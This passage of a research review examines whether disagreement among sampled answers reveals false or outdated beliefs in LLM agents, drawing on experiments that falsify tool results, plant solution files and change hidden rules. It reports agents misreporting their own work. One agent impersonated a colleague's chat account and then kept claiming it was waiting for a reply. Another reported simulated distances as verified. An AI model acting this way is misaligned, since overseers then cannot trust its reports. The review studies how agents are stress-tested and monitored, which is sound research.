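A direct test would be to give an agent a false belief about its environment and see whether its answers then vary more. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*. They altered one tool result partway through a customer service task and measured the model's confidence in its next action. A false result seldom lowered that confidence much, and sometimes raised it.

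### One altered tool result

The tasks came from the retail part of τ²-bench, where the agent has 16 tools for jobs such as looking up an order. Instead of letting the agent find its own way, Xu and colleagues replayed the benchmark's reference solution up to a call that fetches an order's details. They then put one of four results into the agent's history:

- the true record
- the error message that the shop's software produces when a call fails
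- the record with a false order status, taken from the seven statuses the shop uses
- the record with a false payment identifier, which has the right format but does not belong to the customer

Everything before this result was the same in all four versions, so any difference in the model's behaviour came from the result itself. The database kept its true values, so a second lookup would have exposed any false value. Of the 114 tasks, 53 met the researchers' conditions. They could falsify the status in 46 of these and the payment identifier in 37.

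The two falsehoods conflict with the history in different ways. The true payment identifier usually appears word for word earlier in the history, because the agent has already looked up the customer's account. The customer has only described the order in conversation, without stating its true status word for word, so the agent has to work out that the record contradicts the description.

Xu and colleagues then computed two signals. One measures how well the returned text fits what the model has read. For a text *x* of |*x*| tokens, the surprisal per token is

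*S*(*x*) = −(1/|*x*|) ln P(*x* | context).

They calculated this once with only the tool's specification as context (*S₀*) and once with the full history as well (*S₁*), and took the difference *G* = *S₁* − *S₀*. Suppose the model gives a one-token status a probability of 0.2 from the specification alone, and 0.9 once it has read the conversation. Then *G* = 0.11 − 1.61 = −1.50. If the tool instead returns a status whose probability drops from 0.2 to 0.05, *G* is 3.00 − 1.61 = 1.39. A high *G* marks text that is normal for the tool but odd in this conversation. Calculating *G* requires no sampling.

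The other signal is the entropy of the next action. The agent can call one of the 16 tools or reply to the customer, so it has 17 possible actions. Xu and colleagues obtained the probability of each action from the model's token probabilities and calculated the Shannon entropy, which can range from 0 to ln 17, or 2.83 nats. Sampling a very large number of next actions and grouping them by tool would give the same value.

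### Which falsehoods made the model less certain?

When its history contained the true record, Qwen3-8B was almost certain of its next action, with a median entropy of about 0.005 nats. If only two actions share the probability, this entropy corresponds to probabilities of 0.9994 and 0.0006. Ten samples would then all agree 0.9994¹⁰ = 99.4% of the time, and 100 samples about 94% of the time. If more actions shared the probability at the same entropy, agreement would be even more likely.

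An observer would notice a false result only if it raised the entropy a lot. At 0.5 nats, an 80–20 split between two actions, ten samples disagree about 89% of the time. The table compares the three altered results with the true record.

| | Error message | False status | False payment identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 53 | 46 | 37 |
| *G* rose | 45 | 26 | 30 |
| Cases with entropy above 0.01 nats under the true record | 22 | 20 | 16 |
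| Of these, entropy fell below 0.01 nats | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Of these, the most likely action changed | 15 | 6 | 0 |

The error message mostly removed the little uncertainty there was. From then until the end of the replay, it changed the most likely action 28 times. In 16 of these cases, the new action was to read the shop's records again, and 14 of those 16 repeated the failed lookup. Low entropy here reflects a sensible reaction to a visible problem, since an agent whose lookup has failed should look again.

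The false status produced the largest increases in entropy. In 26 cases the model had been nearly certain under the true record, and in two of these the false status raised the entropy above 0.5 nats. One increase was 1.20 nats, which is more than the entropy of an even split among three actions, and ten samples would almost certainly have revealed it. But in 8 of the 20 cases where the model already had some doubt, the false status removed it. The false status also shifted the agent towards riskier actions. It changed the most likely action in 15 cases, and in none of them was the new action to recheck the records. In nine, the new action was one that alters the database, and eight of those used the same tool.

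The false payment identifier had almost no effect on the agent's choice of action. Where the model had been nearly certain, entropy rose by at most 0.002 nats, and the most likely action never changed. The other signal, *G*, usually detected the false identifier when the true one appeared earlier in the history, rising in 30 of 31 such cases. As expected from the proof about unobserved changes, it did not rise in the other six cases, where nothing the agent had read ruled out the false identifier.

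The entropy may have stayed flat partly because actions counted as the same if they called the same tool, even with different arguments. Under this rule, refunding money to the wrong account is the same action as refunding it to the right one. Ma and colleagues found that ignoring arguments made predictions of failure worse on ALFWorld, where the agent had to decide on a destination. Comparing the payment identifiers too might have revealed some disagreement, if the model sometimes copied the correct one from earlier in its history.

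Any effect the altered results had on entropy soon faded, and at every later step the median was within 0.0011 nats of its value under the true record. The effect on actions lasted longer. Two calls after the false status, the most likely action had moved away from the reference solution in 10 of 39 tasks and towards it in one. A median can hide large changes in a minority of tasks, so entropy may have been noticeably higher in some of those ten.

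### How far the result reaches

The experiment covers one small model, Qwen3-8B, in one kind of shop and at one point in each task. The model's near-certainty is not evidence of competence, since *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that it completed 24% of retail tasks when tools and users were unreliable. A stronger model might detect more of the falsehoods, which may or may not show up as disagreement.

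Xu and colleagues also compared each altered case with its unaltered version, which an observer of a real run would not have. To use either signal, the observer would need a threshold that works across tasks, and a rise in *G* in 30 of 37 pairs does not show that one exists.

Computing the probabilities directly picks up differences far too small for ten samples to reveal. But it takes the action from the next token, with no reasoning in between. Samples that each reason from the beginning could vary more, or they could converge on the false record.

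The largest gap is that the experiment measured the model's actions but never asked it to report the order's status. It would probably have repeated the false status, since the models that Zhou, Medina and Chawla tested mostly followed a false passage placed in front of them. But the question might also have led it to compare the record with the customer's account. The experiment shows that false state information often leaves the next action just as certain, but it did not test whether sampled answers about the order's status would be just as uniform.

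### Why entropy can still rise over a whole run

Earlier reports seem to show the opposite. Xu and colleagues summarise them as finding that the entropy of a model's reasoning falls over a clean run as the agent settles on a solution, but rises from the middle onwards when the tools are unreliable. They cite Chen and colleagues and *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 24 models on tasks with faulty inputs.

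The faults in AgentNoiseBench were much more varied than a single false field. Tools failed, cut their output short, gave wrong information, added misleading content or surrounded the answer with irrelevant text. A language model wrote these faults from a prompt that the researchers had tuned to disrupt a strong agent as much as possible while leaving every task solvable. Faulty tools reduced GPT-5.2's score on τ²-bench from 0.81 to 0.61, and GPT-4.1's from 0.56 to 0.30.

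Both findings can be true, partly because they concern different quantities. A model can phrase its reasoning in many ways and still call the same tool, so the entropy of the reasoning can rise while the entropy over 17 actions stays near zero. Xu and colleagues measured entropy over actions for this reason.

In a live run, an agent that receives a bad result may also take a wrong action, read the consequences and grow more confused with each step. Xu and colleagues removed this effect by replaying a fixed sequence of correct actions, so they measured only the effect of the altered text. Entropy that climbs from the middle of a run may reflect problems caused by a false belief the agent formed much earlier.

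Average entropy over many faults can also rise because of only a few of them. If one faulty result in five adds 1 nat and the other four add nothing, the average rises by 0.2 nats, but an observer watching for jumps still misses four faults out of five. False beliefs about the state come from wrong but well-formed records, which, unlike error messages and garbled output, are not obvious to the agent.

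Xu and colleagues also conclude from the earlier work that agents that reason explicitly can be less robust, because they may accept corrupted evidence and build a fluent argument on it. The scores in AgentNoiseBench give mixed support for this. On VitaBench, a set of delivery, shopping and travel tasks, faulty tools reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 38% without reasoning and 52% with it. On τ²-bench, they reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 32% without reasoning and 22% with it.

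### Evidence that agents have and do not use

Sampling cannot expose a false belief when the history contains no evidence against it. But agents often have such evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of the 68 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. In one of those 19, an agent noted that its distances were "simulated" but still reported a list of gyms as verified.

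One of their examples is a clear case of a false state belief. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for Alex to reply. Two observations during the run showed what had happened.

These figures probably overstate how often agents ignore evidence, because the sample contains only failed runs. An agent that notices a contradiction and corrects itself is more likely to succeed, and so be excluded. The labels also came from a language model, Claude, and nobody has yet measured how well they match human labels across the whole scheme. Human annotators had separately marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of that mark in 59% of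 those.

The typical error entered when the run was less than a fifth complete, and the agents then reused it. Such early errors are a problem for a sampling detector because resampling cannot remove an error that is already in the history.

Tests with deliberately planted faults gave similar results. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (October 2026) removed, added or falsified information in tasks for ten models. They then examined 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded on the original task but failed on the altered one. In 27 of these, the model never remarked that any value or conclusion might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt. In the last, it stated the problem clearly, concluded that it could not finish, and stopped without asking the user or checking the source. The model did not suspect in any of the 30 runs that someone had altered its input. Its most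 common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it into the final answer.

This is also a sample of failures, and some alterations only removed information or added clutter, which doesn't necessarily create a false belief. A model that voices no doubt about a value in one run could still give a different value in three samples out of ten. Each altered task had only one run, so the audit can't be used to check whether answers agree across runs.

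### What ten runs would have shown

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) come closest to an answer in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, because they ran each task ten times. They placed a complete solution to the task in the agent's environment, usually as a file called "solution.sh", and recorded whether the agent's commands displayed it and whether the agent then opened or ran it. The table gives their results for gpt-oss-120b. Terminal-Bench consists of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.

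| Benchmark | Runs that displayed the solution | Runs that used it | Tasks where at least one of ten runs used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 82.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 67.4% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 5.3% |

On AppWorld, the agent read in nearly every run that a command "returns the complete solution to this task", but it almost never ran the command. On about 95% of the tasks, all ten runs ignored it, so comparing them would have shown no disagreement. On Terminal-Bench, the runs would usually have differed, but they still agreed more often than they would have if every run had the same 37.1% chance of using the solution. In that case, all ten runs would have ignored it on about 1% of tasks, but they did so on 17.5%.

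Engländer and colleagues tried five temperatures from 0 to 1 on Terminal-Bench, and the rates hardly changed. More reasoning helped on that benchmark, raising the share of runs that used the solution from 11% at the lowest effort to 37% at the highest.

Overlooking a shortcut differs from holding a false belief, since the file contradicts nothing the agent thinks. But the experiment shows that an observation can enter an agent's history without affecting what follows. In runs where the solution appeared but the agent did not use it, a judge model read the agent's subsequent reasoning. On SWE-bench, gpt-oss-120b did not mention the solution in 97% of these runs. The judge found no case, on any benchmark, of gpt-oss-120b rejecting the solution as a possible trap.

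None of the three studies calculated a disagreement score, so any conclusion about sampling has to be inferred from their results. Ten samples can expose evidence that the agent did not use only if at least one of them uses it. The rates above suggest that this would be common on Terminal-Bench and rare on AppWorld.

Asking an agent a direct question may make it more likely to use what it has seen. When Engländer and colleagues interrupted the agent as the solution appeared and asked it to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant, the share of runs that used the solution on Terminal-Bench rose from 37% to 53%. An agent asked ten times where the key is could therefore answer correctly every time, even if it would have gone back to the empty drawer when left alone. In that case, it is more useful to compare the answers with the agent's own notes or next action than with each other.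 The same comparison is useful for agents that acknowledge a problem and carry on, because their reports may be correct in every sample.

### Checking the environment

An agent can get information its history lacks by looking up the current state again. In Xu, Pedersen and colleagues' experiment, a second lookup would have corrected every falsehood, but it was never the agent's most likely action when the status was false, so something other than the agent's own doubt has to trigger the check.

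In *Ask the World Before Acting*, Song and Cai (2026) propose EnvProbe, a method for deciding when an agent should check its beliefs against the environment. The agent keeps a list of beliefs, such as where each object is. Before every action, the software gives each belief a priority equal to the sum of four numbers between 0 and 1: how important the fact is to the task, how closely the next action depends on it, how long ago the agent last verified it, and how unsure the agent says it is. If the highest priority passes a threshold and the agent has checks left, it uses up a step to get the true value of that fact from the environment. The agent then corrects its list and plans again.

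Suppose the agent in the text game is about to fetch the red key. The key's location scores 1.0 for importance because it is essential to the task, 1.0 for dependence because the next action relies on it, 0.8 for age because the agent last saw the key eight steps ago, and 0.05 for uncertainty because the agent is 95% confident of the location. The total is 2.85. A candle the agent doesn't need might score 0.1 for importance, 0 for dependence, 1.0 for age and 0.6 for uncertainty, a total of 1.7. EnvProbe checks the key because its total is higher, whereas a method guided by uncertainty alone would check the candle.

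Song and Cai prove a simple limit on methods of that last kind. If a method checks only beliefs whose uncertainty exceeds some threshold, the share of false beliefs it can find is at most

1 − (false beliefs at or below the threshold) / (all false beliefs).

If an agent holds ten false beliefs, seven of them confidently, checking only its uncertain beliefs will find at most three of the false ones. Uncertainty here is based on the agent's stated confidence, but the same argument applies to vote share or semantic entropy.

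The EnvProbe experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, in three simulated environments whose state could change during the run. The score was the share of beliefs that were correct at the end. In an environment about tools that depend on one another, EnvProbe scored 43.1%, compared with 31.3% for checking at regular intervals. In the other two, which involved locations, doors and routes, it scored 34.1%, compared with 30.3% for regular checks.

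It is less clear whether checking beat not checking. An agent that never checked anything had 38.7% of its beliefs right in the spatial environments, more than EnvProbe. Song and Cai report two different figures for uncertainty-guided checking in those environments, 35.2% and 30.3%, so their comparisons may rest on different sets of runs. In the tool environment, where the gain was largest, they counted no false beliefs corrected by EnvProbe's checks, which they attribute to a fault in the scoring. The results therefore only weakly support this way of choosing what to check.

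The evidence on using uncertainty to choose which beliefs to check is also mixed. In the tool environment, removing the agent's stated uncertainty from the priority raised belief accuracy from 43.1% to 48.8% but lowered task success from 20.5% to 8.2%. Removing the importance of the fact lowered belief accuracy to 27.1%. In the environment with movable objects and locks, which most resembles the text game, uncertainty-guided checking corrected 0.75 false beliefs for every check in the budget, compared with 0.31 for EnvProbe. The 0.75 figure is hard to interpret, because a method that was given the false beliefs in advance corrected only 0.20.

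Whatever these scores are, looking in the drawer gives the agent evidence that ten more answers cannot. Looking takes one or more steps, and a real look can be less reliable than the checks in these simulations, which always returned the truth. Sampling could still help the agent choose which belief to check when several are equally important and equally old, though Song and Cai tested only stated confidence in that role. Agreement among samples should not rule out a check, because the agent would then leave its confident false beliefs unchecked.

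### Keeping a list of beliefs

An agent's uncertainty can also get lost between steps, for example when it finds two locations almost equally likely but records one in its notes as fact. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to preserve this uncertainty by dividing the agent into two models. After each observation, the first model updates a written list of claims about the environment and gives each a label on a seven-step scale: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The second model chooses the action based on the goal, the list and the latest observation, without seeing the rest of the history.

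Singh and colleagues trained both models together by reinforcement learning. The second model earned a reward for completing the task. The first also earned rewards for adding new facts, dropping contradicted ones, matching the game's true state and using the full range of labels. A separate language model judged the list against the true state.

Across three kinds of TextWorld game, Agent-BRACE with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model completed 79.3% of the games on average, compared with 74.0% for an agent with similar training that read its whole history. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the figures were 72.8% and 58.3%. In cooking games, however, the Qwen3 model did better when it read its whole history, completing 75.5% compared with 69.0% for Agent-BRACE.

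The graded labels seem to help. When Singh and colleagues allowed only "confirmed" and "unknown", the average fell from 79.3% to 65.3% for the larger model and from 72.8% to 68.3% for the smaller one. This is evidence that an agent can act better when its doubts stay visible, but it doesn't show that the agent doubts the right beliefs.

Singh and colleagues turned each label into a probability and computed the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better, and stating 50% every time scores 0.25. Over the first 14 steps, the score improved from 0.40 to 0.28. They describe this as staying below the chance level of 0.25, but 0.28 is worse than chance.

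Much of the problem may come from the conversion, which treats "unknown" as a probability of about 0, as if the model had called the claim false. In the early steps, 68% of the claims with that label were true. Each true one adds about 1 to the total before averaging, where a probability of 0.5 would have added 0.25. The confident labels were much more accurate, with at least 95% of "confirmed" claims and 91% of "almost certain" ones true. An observer could therefore trust the list's confident claims in these games but learn little from its doubtful ones.

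Compared with resampling, the list covers many beliefs in one pass and lets an observer check them against the environment. But it can also preserve errors, because the first model receives only its previous list and the latest observation. If it misreads a room description, it can't go back to the original text to correct the mistake. Before a claim enters the list and carries over to later steps, an observer could sample several updates from the same observation and keep the claim tentative if the updates disagree.

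Neither the list nor the extra samples would catch a change that the agent doesn't observe. The first model's instructions reserve "almost certain" for facts that it observed earlier and that nothing has contradicted since. This rule is sound if only the player moves things. In a game with other characters, an agent that saw a key in the drawer forty steps ago would still treat the key's location as almost certain until it opened the drawer again, even if another character had been in the kitchen since.

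## Does disagreement reveal outdated beliefs about the rules?

When someone moves the red key while the agent is elsewhere, the agent's history contains no evidence of the move, but a changed rule produces evidence as soon as the agent relies on the old one. If the game changes the lock on the chest, the red key fails the next time the agent tries it. But keys also jam, so one failure is only weak evidence that the lock has changed. The agent has to decide how many failures justify giving up the old rule, and disagreement among its samples might show an observer that its belief is shifting.

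### What an ideal reasoner would show

Suppose the red key opens the chest 80% of the time under the old rule and never under the new one, and the chance that the rule has changed is 1% before the agent tries the key. A failure has a probability of 0.2 under the old rule and 1 under the new one, so each failure multiplies the odds of a change by five. The odds are 1 to 99 at first, 5 to 99 after one failure and 25 to 99 after two. After *k* failures in a row, the probability of a change is

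π(*k*) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2ᵏ).

The table gives this probability and its entropy. The last column is the chance that ten sampled answers to "Has the rule changed?" would all agree if the answers followed this probability exactly.

| Failures in a row | Probability of a change | Entropy (nats) | Chance that ten samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 61% |
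| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 73% |

Disagreement rises until the third failure and then falls. An agent that ignored the failures would show no disagreement at any point.

A single entropy value is therefore ambiguous. It is 0.19 nats after one failure and 0.14 after five, even though the reasoner's preferred answer changed in between. An observer also has to record which answer is in the majority, and ideally how the scores change from one failure to the next. High entropy is also not a sign of a mistake here. After two failures the old rule still holds in four cases out of five, so an alarm at that point would usually be false.

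Sampled actions would look quite different. Suppose the agent has one attempt left and also holds a hammer, which opens the chest only if the rule has changed. The key succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. A reasoner that always makes the better choice uses the key after two failures and the hammer after three. Its ten sampled actions always agree, so their entropy is 0, as it is for an agent that always reports its best guess. An agent's sampled actions can therefore agree whether it uses the evidence perfectly or ignores it.

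### A game with a known right answer

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, 2026) built almost exactly this game, but with a 5% or 30% chance of a change instead of 1%. They trained small language models from scratch, most with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million games played by a program. The program tried the key first and, after each failure, switched to the hammer with probability π(*k*). So the researchers knew both what the models had learned from and what an ideal reasoner would believe.

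They measured the hammer's share of the probability a model gave to the two tools, p(hammer) / (p(hammer) + p(key)). They computed it from the model's token probabilities and confirmed that estimates from 20 sampled attempts per decision had no systematic error. Resampling the agent's next action would therefore give the same result, apart from chance.

The table compares the models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they played the game and earned a reward for leaving the room in time.

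| Prior chance of a change | Failures | Ideal belief in a change | Hammer, before reinforcement learning | Hammer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Before reinforcement learning, the spread of actions matched the ideal belief almost exactly. Afterwards, the models favoured the better tool more strongly in every row. An agent choosing at the rates in the first two rows would have action entropies of 0.53 and 0.69 nats before this training, and 0.33 and 0.54 nats after it. The training improved the models' decisions, closing 74–95% of the gap in reward between them and the best possible player on new problems. But it rewarded good choices rather than calibrated beliefs, so disagreement among actions became a poorer guide to how uncertain the agent should be.

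The results were worse when the models had rarely seen the hammer used in time. For these tests, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mixed in games played by a second program that kept trying the key until it had failed four times. When an early switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions made after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned to switch. Reinforcement learning instead cut the small probability that the models had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half. This happened because the algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same problem, and if none of them uses the hammer and wins, the group does not make the hammer more likely. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs did learn to switch.

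Sampling would miss this kind of outdated belief. A model that chooses the hammer once in 232 decisions would choose the key in all ten samples 96% of the time. Yet after two failures, an ideal reasoner would think it more likely than not that the rule had changed.

Of the 210 training runs near this boundary, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules in the test, 53 for all nine, and the other 19 for only some. The same training recipe can therefore produce one agent that abandons a failed tool and another that does not, so an observer could not assume that agreement meant the same thing in both.

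### Do larger models follow the evidence?

Nobody knows what prior chance of a rule change ordinary pretraining gives a model, which makes the model's reactions harder to judge. In a first test of OLMo-3-7B, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues told the model that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time. After one failure, the final version of the model switched tools 95% of the time when the association between tool and obstacle was weakest, and 74% when it was strongest. With one attempt left, switching after one failure is the better choice only if the prior chance of a rule change is above about 14%. The model may have switched too soon, but its instructions did not state that chance. It was also more likely to choose the other tool before any failure when the association was weak.

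A simpler experiment with coin flips shows most clearly how a pretrained model responds when a rule changes. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models a sequence of 100 flips. The first 50 came from a coin that lands on heads 75% of the time, and the rest from one that lands on heads 25% of the time. At each flip, they recorded the probability each model gave to heads coming next.

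The models' predictions followed the change and were close to those of a Bayesian reasoner that gradually discounts old flips. The reasoner keeps a weight for heads, *α*, and one for tails, *β*. At each flip it multiplies both by a factor *γ*, adds 1 to the weight for the side that came up, and predicts heads with probability *α*/(*α* + *β*). If *γ* is 0.9, its estimate typically takes about seven flips after the change to fall from 75% to 50%. The same fall takes all 50 remaining flips if *γ* is 1, because old flips then count in full. The *γ* that best fit the models' predictions was slightly below 1.

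Entropy is a limited warning signal for predictions of this kind because it is the same whether the model still believes the old rule or has fully adopted the new one. It is 0.56 nats when the model expects 75% heads, rises to 0.69 at 50%, and returns to 0.56 at 25%. Most of that entropy comes from the randomness of the coin, so an observer would learn more by asking the model which coin is in use.

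Other experiments give conflicting results on whether models react too little or too much. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used a card-sorting test in which the correct sorting rule changes several times and the only clue is whether each answer was right. It reports that models kept making errors that followed the previous rule, even though the instructions had told them the rule would change, and that these errors did not decline with more exposure to the new rule. *Code over Words* (2026) tested models on Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which movable blocks of text set the rules, so that a wall can become the player's character. Models often kept to the familiar meaning of a wall, and larger models did worse than smaller ones when the conflict was strong.

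*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found the opposite problem, that agents changed their beliefs too much. It inferred those beliefs in two ways, from the agents' reasoning and from the experiments they proposed. A rational agent's beliefs should move, on average, only as much as its uncertainty falls. By both measures, these agents' beliefs moved more than that, which rules out stubborn attachment to their first ideas. However, the agents were searching for good candidates rather than responding to a changed rule, and they may have held weaker expectations about biochemistry than the models in the other tests held about walls.

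An agent that overreacts would produce disagreement after ordinary bad luck, and one that sticks to the old rule would produce none after a real change. A sampling-score threshold tuned on one agent could therefore fail on another.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that repeated runs can differ after a rule change. It tested Centaur, a model that imitates participants in psychology experiments. Centaur repeatedly chose between two options, and the reward moved from one to the other partway through. Across 32 runs with different random seeds, its tendency to leave the old option was weak and varied widely, and in some runs it never switched. Comparing the runs would have exposed this inconsistency, but ten samples from a run in which Centaur never switched might still have agreed with each other.

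### Reports before and after a hidden change

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) asks agents directly what they believe about the rules before and after an unannounced change. In each of 256 episodes, an agent receives 96 cases in batches of eight and chooses one of four actions for each case. In one episode, for example, it supervises a factory's schedule and decides how strongly to intervene in a delayed order. Every case has eight measurements, but only three affect which action is best. Each of those three makes a strong intervention either more or less suitable.

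After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, one of the three measurements stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third reverses its effect. Before each batch, the agent may invent up to 16 test cases and see how good every action would be. Just before the change and again at the end, it lists the measurements it thinks matter and the direction of each effect. The score for recognising the change compares the differences between the two lists with the true differences, penalising omissions and false additions.

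The last column of the table shows how often the agent identified exactly the right three measurements before the change, whether or not it had their directions right.

| Model | Score for recognising the change (%) | Identical reports before and after (%) | Right three measurements before the change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.7 | 12.1 | 43.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.6 | 21.9 | 38.3 |
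| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.5 | 29.4 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 | 54.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 29.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10.3 | 44.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10.0 | 65.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3 | 33.3 | 0.4 |

Agents gave identical reports in 36.3% of the 2,037 episodes where both reports were complete. Some of these reports repeated a rule that was never true, rather than one that had become outdated. Llama-3.1-8B almost never found the right measurements, so nearly all of its identical reports must have been wrong from the start.

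The benchmark collected only one report at each point, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. Its results show that reported beliefs often stayed the same, but they don't establish that semantic entropy was low. Suppose a model gave the old rule a probability of 0.95 before the change and 0.55 after it. At temperature 0, it would report the old rule both times, but ten samples at temperature 1 would probably reveal the increased uncertainty.

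The agents had some evidence of the change. For the six models that had been doing better than chance, scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change, and those scores stayed in the history. But the software removed the details of past cases, so an agent that ran no new tests could see that its choices had become worse but not why. Many rules would fit that evidence, and an ideal reasoner's samples would be spread across them. Giving the same report before and after such a drop suggests that the agent did not use the evidence, though only resampling could show whether it had become less sure.

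Repeating an old test is a good way to detect a change, since a different result for the same case means the rule has changed. Within each model, recognition was better in episodes where the agent repeated more earlier tests, with a rank correlation of 0.37. On average, GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one test per episode, while Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated about ten. But making the agents run more tests did not raise their average performance, and GPT-6 Sol's fell from 61.9% to 54.0%, so it also matters which tests agents choose and how they use the results.

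GPT-6 Sol ran a good test in the factory example but failed to use the result. Under the old rule, a rising production rate made strong intervention less suitable, and the rule change reversed this. The agent then tested two cases that differed only in whether the production rate was rising or falling. A rising rate increased the score for authorising overtime from −0.08 to 0.12 and lowered the score for a milder action from 0.67 to 0.51, which contradicts the old rule. At the end, the agent correctly named the new measurement but still gave the old direction for the production rate. Overall, agents recovered 33.5% of the changes to the set of measurements that mattered and only 10.8% of the reversals in direction. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it gives the right direction both before and after the change.

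### Strategies that stop working

Agents also rely on rules they learned in training and have never tested in the current environment. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one of these rules is false. Their software, AGNI, starts with a successful run on a command-line task and finds an assumption the run depended on, such as the agent being able to save files in the workspace folder. It then makes that assumption false without telling the agent, for example by making the folder read-only. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the original solution now fails and an adapted one succeeds. Some alterations change the system's state and others change its rules, so the results cover beliefs about both.

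Seven models attempted every task five times. On the largest of three task sets, their average success rate fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the altered ones. Models that did better on the original tasks did not always do better on the altered ones. GPT-5.4 mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89.4% to 74.2%.

A judge model read the runs on the altered tasks and recorded how far each agent got. The agents usually ran into the changed part of the system, so a lack of evidence was seldom the problem.

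| Model | Recognised that something was different | Identified the cause | Changed its strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% |

The two models noticed the change equally often, but Grok-4.20 was much less likely to work out what it was. Weaker models also retried failed approaches more often. When Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues added a description of the change to the instructions, the models regained an average of 71.7% of their lost success.

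The researchers did not calculate disagreement among the five runs, but the table suggests that it would depend on what the agent is asked. An agent that has noticed a problem should say yes in every sample when asked whether something is wrong. When asked for the cause, it may give different answers across samples if it has not found one, or it may blame a typing error every time, which would not show up as disagreement.

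Training had effects similar to those in the text puzzles. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on such tasks from 36.3% to 56.9%, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on altered ones. When half of the training tasks were altered versions of the other half, the success rate on new altered tasks reached 29.5%. Agents seem to need practice on tasks where changing strategy leads to success.

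An agent may have correct beliefs about the rules and still fail because it does not act on them. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) hides what each tool does, makes tools fail at random and changes some of them during the session. Together, these difficulties cut task completion from 93% to 3%. The models built and kept an accurate record of how the tools behaved, but did not use it when the environment changed. Repeated samples of their beliefs might therefore have agreed on correct answers while the models were failing the task. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a different failure in a grid game with hidden rules and changing conditions, where some agents committed too early to one idea of how the game worked. The game also had noisy observations and unreliable moves, so its main results do not isolate the effect of a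 changed rule.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured vote share, SelfCheckGPT scores or semantic entropy for an agent's beliefs about the rules before and after a rule change. The coin-flip and text-puzzle experiments come closest, but they measure the probabilities of the next flip's result and of two possible actions, not the probabilities of sampled statements about the rules.

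A researcher could test this directly with the chest by freezing the history after each failure, asking the agent ten times whether the rule has changed, and sampling its next action ten times. Because the researcher sets the chance of a rule change and the chance of a jam, they could compare the results with the ideal probabilities. Agents with the same history would get the same scores whether the rule had changed or the key had jammed, so the test would have to examine how the scores change after further failures. It should also vary what the agent remembers. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing ways of handling memory and exposing failures caused by outdated context.

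### Sampling several possible rules

An observer can ask the agent to state the rule rather than answer yes or no. Suppose the red key has just failed to open a blue chest, and ten samples give four different explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts for three possible tests.

| Proposed rule | Samples | Red key again | Blue key | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The red key still works four times in five | 4 | Probably opens | Fails | Fails |
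| Every chest now needs the blue key | 3 | Fails | Opens | Fails |
| A chest needs a key of its own colour | 2 | Fails | Opens | Fails |
| Only the hammer opens the chest | 1 | Fails | Fails | Opens |

The samples have an entropy of 1.28 nats when counted as four different rules. The second and third rules make the same predictions for this chest, so grouping the samples by prediction gives a 4-5-1 split and an entropy of 0.94 nats. If the observer adds a green chest to the test, these two rules fall into separate groups again, because only one of them predicts that the blue key will open it.

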